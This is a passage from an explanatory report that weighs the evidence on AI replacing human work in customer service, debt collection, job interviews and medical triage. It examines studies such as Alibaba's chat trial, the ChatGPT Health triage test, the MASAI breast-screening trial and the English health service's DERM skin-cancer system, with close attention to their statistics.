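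The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week was disputed, and it was also too small to justify 45 redundancies by itself. Spread over 45 full-time jobs, it is about nine calls per person per day. If each call takes 15 minutes of paid time, including notes and the wait for the next call, 2,000 calls would occupy about 13 people. The bank may have expected other savings, or the jobs may have involved more than answering calls.

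A bank could settle most of this by sending a random tenth of callers straight to the staff and the rest to the bot. It could then compare how many calls per thousand callers reach an employee within the next week in each group. Growth in demand would affect both groups equally, so the difference would measure the bot's effect on workload. The bank could use the same callers to measure whether the bot solved their problems.

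### Supervised AI at Alibaba

Alibaba ran a similar randomised test on Taobao, its main online marketplace in China, but assigned workers instead of customers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The system, which Alibaba developed in May 2024, used a large language model to identify the customer's problem, ask follow-up questions and carry out standard procedures. It handled only chats about standardised issues, and a worker supervised each chat and could take over.

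From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the system while handling their other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without it. The analysis covers 680,676 chats and compares how each group's results changed from the previous two weeks.

| Effect of introducing the AI system | Chats open to the AI | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all chats | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
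| Time per chat | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |

The last column shows faster service with no loss of quality in the average chat, but customers whose chats went to the AI gave clearly lower ratings. Those chats were only 6% of the total, and a small improvement in the other 94% more than made up for them.

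Wang and colleagues conclude that the system had limited effects on repeat contact, but the evidence for the chats open to the AI is weaker than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of about five points, so the system would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points. Repeating the analysis by the hour instead of by the day gave a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. An increase of that size would be modest, since 43% of all Taobao chats led to a repeat contact anyway, but the experiment can't rule it out.

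Another weakness of the ratings is that customers rated only 17% of chats. The share was similar for both groups of workers, but that comparison mostly reflects chats that didn't involve the AI. If angry customers were especially likely to leave a rating after chatting with the AI, the drop of 0.41 is overstated, but the share of customers who left ratings would have to differ a good deal between the AI and the staff to explain the whole drop.

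The system worked under close supervision and finished only 35% of its chats by itself. A worker took over the rest. An algorithm transferred some of these chats because the problem had moved beyond the system's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. In others, the worker stepped in before the algorithm did. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

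| What happened | Share of AI chats | Time | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
| Algorithm transferred a technical problem | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Algorithm transferred a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

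The times in this table are exact conversions from the paper's logarithmic scale. The paper reports changes on that scale directly as percentages, which is accurate for small changes but overstates a 48% fall as 64.6%.

The top row comes closest to a test of replacing workers with AI. When the AI finished alone, customers spent about half as long in the chat as those served by human workers and came back about as often, but they rated the service nearly a full point lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the system communicated. Roughly two-thirds of the overall drop in ratings came from these chats, which the monitoring algorithms had treated as successful.

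These comparisons are less reliable than the experiment as a whole, because Alibaba did not randomly decide which chats would go wrong. The matching used the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's record, all of which date from before any trouble. A chat in which the customer later loses patience is likely to be harder than its match, so some of the damage in the third row would probably have occurred with a human worker too. The top row has the opposite bias, because chats that the AI finished alone were probably easier than their matches, but their ratings still fell.

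Workers also seem to have put less effort into helping frustrated customers. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 for technical problems, and they offered fewer solutions and asked fewer useful questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as lost causes, since the algorithm tended to transfer them late, when the customer was already upset. Pay may also have contributed, because workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats that only people handled, but Alibaba seems to have paid them by volume alone for the chats open to the AI.

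That difference in pay might also help explain why ratings rose in the other chats, although the researchers give another reason. With the AI taking some of their load, workers switched away from these customers less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to someone else. An employer who dismissed the workers would lose this benefit, along with the people who took over 65% of the AI's chats. The system finished only about 4,000 of the 680,676 chats in the analysis by itself, or 0.6%, although that total includes chats from workers without the system and from before its introduction.

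### Persuading borrowers to repay

AI was much less effective than human staff at collecting debts for a Chinese online lender. Debt collectors call people who would rather not answer, whereas Taobao's customers had contacted the company for help. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied debts that became overdue between April 2021 and late 2022. The lender's AI callers were far more primitive than today's voice agents. They spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and chose a scripted response.

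The lender permanently assigned nearly all overdue debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining to AI callers. For larger debts, people took over by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so the researchers could compare borrowers just below and just above the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. They measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount and counted later repayments slightly less. After 30 days, borrowers below the cut-off had repaid about nine percentage points less. The gap narrowed to about five points after a year, partly because the AI kept calling almost twice a day long after the human callers had eased off.

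This comparison probably understates the AI's early disadvantage, because AI callers also handled about 80% of the debts just above the cut-off for the first few days. The comparison applies only to very small debts.

To test AI on larger debts, the lender took a random 10% of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time each month and randomly split them in half. People called one half from the start. AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day, and people took over on the sixth. By the fifth day, the AI's borrowers had repaid 12 points less. Once people took over, the gap shrank to two points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but it was still 0.7 after a year.

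Call records from the first day of contact suggest some reasons for the gap. Human callers rang each borrower about 29% more often, and the shorter time between their calls explains up to two points of that day's nine-point gap. Most of the difference arose during the conversations. Borrowers who answered an AI call were 21 points less likely to promise to pay, and those who promised were less likely to keep the promise. Borrowers didn't hang up on the AI any faster at the start, so immediate refusal to talk to a machine isn't the main explanation.

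Until April 2022, human callers also pressured borrowers by phoning their "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, within the first few days, and they did this much more often than the AI. Over the first four days, the AI trailed by 13.3 points before the lender stopped these early calls and by 9.4 points afterwards. The tactic therefore accounts for part of the staff's lead, and many people would not call that part better work. Repayment is the right measure of what the lender gains, but a regulator might also count complaints, harassment and borrowers who repaid by taking on new debt. The AI might do better on some of these.

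After the researchers subtracted the callers' pay, the AI's shortfall on the smallest debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. In the randomised test, people still brought in more money from larger debts, but the difference after a year was less than half a percent of the overdue amount. These figures leave out the costs of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers and of developing the AI. Given these results, a lender could reasonably use AI for its smallest debts, even though the AI collects less.

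### Interviewing job applicants

The strongest result in AI's favour comes from a more recent system and a more cooperative group of people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Of the 67,056 eligible applicants, it randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the rest choose. The agent used a large language model, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

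| Outcome, as a share of all assigned applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about eight more people still being in the job a month later, with a margin of error of about four. In a survey, 48% of the company's recruiters predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and only 13% predicted that they would raise it.

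The analysis is unusually fair to the human interviewers because it counts every applicant under their randomly assigned interviewer, even when the AI interview failed. About 5% of applicants in the AI group refused to continue with an AI, and technical faults disrupted another 7% of the interviews.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they scored lower on the language and reasoning tests than those who picked a person. The lottery mattered because if the company had let everyone choose and then compared the two groups, the AI would have interviewed weaker applicants.

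Interview transcripts suggest a reason for the higher offer rate. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters often ended an interview early when an applicant seemed unsuitable, while the AI tended to keep going. The AI may therefore have given some applicants a chance to show strengths that a recruiter would have missed.

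The AI group's better results may also be due to the recruiters rather than the interviews. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made the hiring decision, knowing whether an AI had conducted it. The recruiters may have been more generous to applicants they had not spoken to, and a company that makes more offers will usually end up with more people in work. Among applicants who received an offer, 55.6% of the AI group and 53.1% of the human group were still employed after a month, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who started work, 82% of each group were still employed after a month.

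If the recruiters had lowered their standards, however, the extra hires should have left sooner, and there is no sign that they did. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers were no less productive. The AI interviews were therefore probably at least as good as the human ones for this purpose. It is less certain that they were better, because the company might have achieved the same gain by telling its recruiters to make slightly more offers after their own interviews.

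Other benefits were limited. The AI could call applicants at any hour, so interviews happened sooner, but recruiters took longer to review them. For remote applicants who went on to start work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a person. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages, while an AI interview might cost from $1.30 to $3.03. At the highest price, the AI would never pay for itself in the Philippines, but it would quickly do so in a country with high wages.

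After the study ended, Jabarian became chief AI economist at PSG Global Solutions, an unpaid advisory post. The researchers had preregistered the experiment, and the company had no role in the analysis. A more important limit is that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out in a review of AI recruitment systems.

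### What short tests miss

A 30-day test of the lender's AI callers would have shown that four days of AI contact cost less than one percent of the overdue payment. An employer might well accept that loss, but the same borrowers were also more likely to fall behind on later payments, which a measure of the original debt would not include. Among borrowers with another monthly payment to come, 60% of those called only by people missed it, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for those the AI had called first. A year later, the difference was still 1.3 points. A difference of one to two points a month amounts to roughly 120 to 240 additional late payments over a year for every 1,000 borrowers with that long left to pay.

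A poor first call does not always do lasting harm. When a human caller made the first call on a weekend or was new to the job, borrowers repaid less at first but soon caught up. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with an AI damages the relationship in a way that an ineffective human call does not. They acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because even the weaker human callers did much better than the AI. A person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same damage.

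Testing an AI only over the days it handles can also exaggerate an improvement. The lender upgraded its AI several times and randomly assigned borrowers to the old or new version. Between the first and fourth versions in the study, the amount collected in the AI's five days rose by three points. But when people took over on the sixth day, they collected about two points less than they had after the first version, apparently because the better AI had already reached the borrowers who were easiest to persuade. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the newer version did not detectably reduce the later missed payments.

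Alibaba extended its AI system to all workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the experiment ended. Customers from the last week still had up to seven days to return about the same problem, so the company can't have waited for the full count of repeat contacts. The rollout also removed the comparison group, so nobody can now use the experiment to learn whether customers who disliked the AI bought less from Taobao that winter, or whether workers lost skills as they handled fewer routine chats.

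One month is a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian and Henkel cite estimates that up to 60% of call centre workers leave within a year, so most departures happen after their measurement ends. An interviewer may be better at choosing people who will stay for a month without being better at choosing people who will stay for a year.

*Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers in research interviews by chat. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews, repaired the system and analysed the remaining 41 interviews, AI and human. This is a reasonable way to compare the repaired system with people, and leaving out the whole first day did not change their conclusions. But an employer who wants to know what would happen after replacing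 its interviewers needs to count the failures, as Jabarian and Henkel did, because applicants or customers would have experienced them.

AI has done best so far where the other person wants the conversation to succeed. Job applicants had good reason to answer questions fully, and the AI asked more questions. Shoppers with a routine problem spent about 17% less time in the chat when the AI was involved, though they rated the service lower. Borrowers had a reason to resist, and the AI could not put the same pressure on them as human callers could. Sales may fall in between. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient staff, but their success fell by about 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were machines.

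The age of the technology could explain much of the pattern. The AI debt collectors used scripts from 2021 and 2022, Alibaba's system dates from 2024, and the interviewer that matched its human counterparts was the newest of the three. A current voice agent would almost certainly converse better with borrowers than the lender's scripted callers did. It is harder to predict whether borrowers would feel as bound by a promise to it as by one to a person, since that may depend on knowing that the caller is a machine. A lender could find out by repeating the lottery with a current system and following the borrowers for a full year.

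## Medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. A patient who gets wrong advice about how soon to seek care may not have the chance to ask again, as a customer with a wrong answer usually does. Under-triage, judging a case less urgent than it is, can leave someone who is having a stroke waiting at home. Over-triage, judging a case more urgent than it is, sends people to hospital who don't need to go, exposes some of them to unnecessary tests and makes other patients wait longer.

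### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose 1,000 people call a medical phone line, and 50 of them need emergency care. The table shows how the line's nurses and two AI systems sort the same callers.

| | Nurses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, of 50 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Other callers sent to hospital needlessly, of 950 | 146 | 95 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 90% |

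Both systems triage 90% of callers correctly, but System B misses eight times as many emergencies as System A. Telling all 1,000 callers to stay at home would be correct for 95% of them but would miss every emergency.

Researchers therefore usually report both sensitivity, the share of emergencies that a service recognises, and specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly classes as less urgent. System A scores 90% on both, while System B has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of about 94%.

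Even with both figures, which service is better may depend on how bad each error is. Compared with the nurses, System A sends 51 fewer people to hospital needlessly but misses one more emergency. The nurses are better only if missing an emergency is more than 51 times as bad as a needless trip. Many people would accept that ratio for a stroke but not for a broken finger, so whoever runs the phone line should decide how much worse a missed emergency is before seeing the results.

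### Babylon's claim to match doctors

One of the best-known early claims that AI could match doctors at triage came from Babylon Health, a British company with a symptom-checking chatbot. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked for Babylon, tested the system on 100 written cases. General practitioners (GPs) played the patients, and seven other GPs, whom Babylon had hired for the test, acted as the doctors. Each doctor saw 47 to 78 of the cases.

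An independent senior doctor set the range of acceptable urgency for each case. Razzaki and colleagues called advice "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the bottom of that range, and "appropriate" if it fell within the range. They then repeated the scoring with ranges set by three of Babylon's own GPs.

| Who set the acceptable range | Safe: Babylon | Safe: doctors | Appropriate: Babylon | Appropriate: doctors |
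|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 97.0% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Babylon GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| Babylon GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Babylon GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

By the independent judge's ranges, the system under-triaged 3% of cases and the doctors 6.9%. But the system over-triaged 7% and the doctors 2.6%, so the two were almost equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. A system can easily be rated "safe" by being cautious, since a chatbot that always called an ambulance would score 100%.

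The system's four-point lead on safety has a margin of error of about four points, even if every consultation counts as independent. On appropriateness, it ranged from nearly ten points behind the doctors to more than three points ahead, depending on whose ranges Babylon used.

The test's design probably helped the system too. Every case involved a condition the system already covered, so none involved skin problems, pregnancy or children. GPs playing patients are also likely to describe symptoms more clearly than most people. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not translate directly to real-world safety and called for larger studies with real patients. Later in 2018, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong replied in *The Lancet* that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system would do better than doctors in a realistic setting, and that the system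 might do worse.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

Language models have since replaced hand-built systems like Babylon's, but researchers still test them largely on written cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service OpenAI offers within ChatGPT. They ran the test from 9 to 11 January 2026, when the service apparently used a version of GPT-5 mini. Three physicians classified each case independently, then agreed on a reference answer from four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

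The main test used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with measurements such as blood tests and once without. The researchers made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, which gave 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, the result that attracted the most attention. That figure comes from 64 prompts about just two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The researchers also tested four emergencies with more obvious symptoms.

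| Emergency | Prompts | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |
| All six | 192 | 33 (17%) |

The under-triage rate is 52% or 17%, depending on which emergencies are included. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice, because the mix of cases differed from what real users bring.

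Among the 480 prompts with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was too urgent 119 times and not urgent enough 43 times. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it told 65% to see a doctor.

ChatGPT Health also behaved erratically at times. In one scenario, where a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, it displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions without measurements but in none of the 16 that included them.

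The results include no scores for nurses or doctors given the same prompts, so they can show that the service makes dangerous errors, but not whether it makes more of them than people do.

### How the answer format changes the result

The answer format may also have affected the score. The prompts required ChatGPT Health to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format. The table covers the four written cases that produced the 51.6%.

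| Format | Answers scored as under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, with a free-text answer | 35% |
| Patient-style message, with a free-text answer | 50% |
| Patient-style message, with one letter | 21% |

All the patient-style, free-text answers counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours. Many told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models in the test, also scored the free-text answers and had to convert this conditional advice into a single letter. A phone nurse would ask for the reading and then decide, but these tests ended after the first reply.

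The effect can also go the other way. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of their answers when they had to choose a lettered option, and in 100% when they could write freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate depends heavily on the format, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. The format also doesn't explain every failure. When given the original prompt for the asthma case with measurements, the six newer models chose the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 versions. This suggests a weakness in the model or the service. However, a physician who checked a sample of the answers disagreed with the reference answer for asthma, so the correct level of urgency is open to dispute. Giving the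 same prompts to triage nurses would show whether they also disagree with the reference answer.

### From correct advice to what patients do

A model can give good advice on a written case and still fail to help a patient who describes the problem badly. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses the ChatGPT Health test alongside a randomised study of this problem by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). Members of the public received medical scenarios and had to decide what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used a language model, and the others used whatever source they would normally use. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers in advance. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly than when participants used them. Participants with a model did no better than those without one.

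Such a gap can arise when patients leave out symptoms or ignore advice. Suppose a model gives the right advice to 90% of patients who mention every important symptom and to 50% of those who leave one out. If half of patients leave one out, the model advises 70% correctly. If a fifth of the correctly advised patients ignore the advice, only 56% of all patients get the right care because of it. Some patients also leave out symptoms when speaking to nurses or ignore their advice, but nurses can ask questions and notice when a caller sounds breathless. A fair test would therefore compare what patients do after using the model with what they do after speaking to a nurse.

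The models in Bean and colleagues' study, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, but a high score on complete written cases would not establish that. Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, expects models to improve but thinks human clinicians are still better at real triage.

In emergency departments and on phone lines, AI would often replace nurses, but neither Babylon nor the ChatGPT Health test measured how well nurses perform. A hospital could compare an AI system with its nurses in a shadow test, provided that the system collected its own information instead of relying on notes that a nurse typed after examining the patient.

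The reference answer must also be chosen carefully. If a nurse rushes a patient to treatment and the patient recovers quickly enough to avoid intensive care, a test that counts only intensive care admissions as emergencies would score the nurse's good decision as over-triage. A panel of doctors who judged from the full record how urgent the case was on arrival would avoid this mistake.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

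The best evidence on AI triage comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, in which AI sorted breast scans instead of patients' symptoms. In standard screening there, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara replaced the second reader on most scans, but a radiologist still read every one.

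*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening from April 2021 to December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This measure largely avoids the problem of selective labels because doctors may find a missed cancer in either group when the woman develops symptoms, regardless of what the radiologists decided.

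The researchers set the non-inferiority margin in advance at an interval cancer rate 20% higher than under standard screening, which allows about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
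| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts come from *Screening performance and characteristics*, an earlier analysis of the trial, and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, but not that it reduced interval cancers. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past the 20% margin for non-inferiority.

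The higher sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later or, in some cases, never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, says a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Following the women through later rounds of screening would help settle this.

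AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the same paper. A health service could use this result to justify replacing many second readings, but not removing radiologists altogether, because the trial had no group in which AI read scans alone.

The result also comes from one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past scans from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rules more than half of those scans would have gone to a single radiologist. Scoring better on cancers that radiologists already find may not reduce the number missed.

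### Skin cancer triage without a dermatologist

The English health service lets an AI system discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer by itself. When a GP makes an urgent referral for a suspicious mole or other lesion, a member of staff photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens. DERM, a system made by the London company Skin Analytics, then classifies the image. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the image. Dermatologists review the cases it labels cancer or pre-cancer.

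The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on treatments and technology. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the health service used DERM. After a procedural challenge, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, under which it would have recommended conditional use. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allowed DERM's use for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

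NICE compared DERM with two alternatives, dermatologists who assess photographs remotely and dermatologists who see patients in person. One study covered each.

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote dermatologists** | | |
| Sensitivity | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Specificity | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| **In-person dermatologists** | | |
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 45.0% | 77.4% |

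DERM did about as well as the remote dermatologists, but the in-person dermatologists cleared many more harmless lesions than DERM did. NICE concluded that there was "no evidence to suggest" that DERM was less sensitive than either group. It also noted that neither study had tested for equivalence, so this conclusion is much weaker than a finding of non-inferiority. The confidence intervals in the remote comparison are wide. A rough calculation that treats the two sensitivity figures as independent gives a range for DERM from about 12 percentage points below the dermatologists to six points above.

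A few percentage points of sensitivity matter when many patients are assessed. NICE reports that 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, or 600 in every 10,000. It also cites an estimate that clinician review of DERM's decisions could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If DERM could assess all 10,000 patients, it would miss 30 cancers by itself and about 12 with review. In practice, about a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, for example because of hair or their position on the body.

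Until more data are available, NICE requires a clinician to review DERM's decisions for people with black or brown skin, because the studies included very few such patients. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) also requires evidence on accuracy in this group and on how DERM affects appointments, biopsies, costs and the time to diagnosis. It suggests comparing clinics that use DERM with similar clinics that don't, or comparing clinics before and after they introduce it, but does not require random assignment. Skin Analytics is responsible for collecting the data, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data arrive late or seem unlikely to answer the questions.

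In March 2026, NICE reclassified the comparison of accuracy between DERM and remote dermatologists from essential to supporting evidence. NICE's plan describes the existing evidence for this comparison as good but indirect. NICE can therefore recommend DERM without a new direct comparison with the doctors whose work it takes over.

#### What DERM's accuracy figures mean

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the health service began introducing DERM at all 18 hospital trusts in South East England in October 2026. The company's monitoring data show that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 94% of urgent referrals are not cancer and a clinic that discharged patients at random would be right 94% of the time.

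According to an official answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Skin Cancer*, DERM can tell benign lesions from cancers with "nearly 99.7% accuracy". That can't be its accuracy in the ordinary sense. If 60 of 1,000 lesions were cancers, a system with 95% sensitivity and 42% specificity (the specificity the company used in its economic model) would classify about 452 lesions correctly, or 45%. But about 99.2% of the lesions it cleared would be benign. Low specificity may be acceptable for the sake of catching cancers, but readers can't see it from the 99.7% figure.

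The company's supporters also cite a comparison by the consultancy Edge Health, *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*. It found that when ruling out melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, dermatologists were right 98.9% of the time and DERM was right 99.8% of the time. The dermatologists' figure comes from a pooled analysis of other studies, so the two sides did not assess the same lesions. Differences between the cases could explain some or all of the gap, even though melanoma rates were similar.

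#### An independent check in Manchester

Dermatologists in the health service have published a more independent test. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their Greater Manchester hospital trust from November 2024. Among the 353 lesions with laboratory results, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and the dermatologists 88.5%. DERM's specificity was 21% and the dermatologists' was 61%.

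DERM's lead on sensitivity is less clear than it looks. The study counted a dermatologist as wrong if the first diagnosis on the biopsy request was not cancer. But the dermatologist had been worried enough to order the biopsy, so the patient got the right care. The study also can't count cancers in lesions that nobody biopsied, which is the selective labels problem again. Similarly, the specificities are low because the harmless lesions that reach a laboratory tend to look suspicious.

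The results for patients whom DERM would have discharged are more useful for judging replacement. At this trust, a dermatologist reviewed all such decisions remotely. Of 311 lesions reviewed after DERM had suggested a diagnosis, four that DERM had called benign were cancer. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one was a more dangerous squamous cell carcinoma. If DERM had called all 311 benign, it was wrong about at least 1.3% of them. The 95% range is roughly 0.4% to 3.3%, which includes the company's figure of 0.5%. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human review may be premature.

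NICE cites an earlier study of two trusts in which human reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. Some of those patients may have needed to see a dermatologist, but if most did not, the reviewers used up much of the time DERM was meant to save.

#### Other AI systems and other doctors

Results for DERM do not carry over to other AI systems, even much newer ones. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable general models available that October, on 200 biopsied lesions. Each model chose the right diagnosis from six options for about 42% of the lesions. An image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had adapted using public skin images, was right for 62%. No dermatologist assessed the same lesions, so the test compares the systems only with each other.

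The result also depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. In a study by Anriot and colleagues, an AI model diagnosed skin lesions better than less experienced clinicians but not as well as experts, according to *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026).

### When the alternative is a long wait or no care

Comparing AI with a good dermatologist may seem unfair to a patient who can't see one. Dermatology in England had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in July 2024, and only 63% of patients were seen within the 18-week target. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, Skin Analytics argued that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent waiting lists, and that the delays fall disproportionately on older, Black and Asian patients. If DERM clears harmless lesions quickly, dermatologists could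 reach those cancers sooner. On this view, a system can save lives even if it misses slightly more cancers than a dermatologist would.

The argument is serious, but the patients who take the risk are not the ones waiting longest. DERM sorts urgent referrals, and the health service aims to diagnose or rule out cancer in those patients within 28 days. Most of them would otherwise have a dermatologist look at their lesion, so the dermatologist is still the right comparator. The benefit goes mainly to people on the routine list, and only if dermatologists use the time saved to see them.

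Suppose that, for every 10,000 urgent referrals, dropping human review leads to 18 more missed cancers but frees enough time for 3,000 routine appointments. Those appointments would find 15 cancers sooner if one routine patient in 200 has an undiagnosed cancer, or 30 if one in 100 does. The length of the delays also matters, because a patient wrongly told that a lesion is benign may go undiagnosed for much longer than one still on a waiting list.

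To support the argument, a health service would need more than accuracy studies. It would have to record how long similar patients wait without the system, and whether dermatologists spend the time saved on the routine list. NICE found it unclear whether DERM frees capacity overall, because some patients who leave the urgent pathway still need a routine appointment for another skin condition. The health service would also have to compare the stage at which cancers are diagnosed on both lists, including cancers in patients whom DERM had discharged. Introducing the system at randomly chosen trusts first would make that comparison much more reliable.

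It would also have to consider other ways to shorten the wait. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the study that compared DERM with remote dermatologists, notes that about a quarter of consultant dermatologist posts in the UK are unfilled. Hiring may not be realistic for a hospital that can't recruit, but having existing dermatologists assess more photographs remotely might be. NICE judged that DERM could be cost-effective compared with in-person appointments, but was less certain of this when the comparison was with a well-run remote service.

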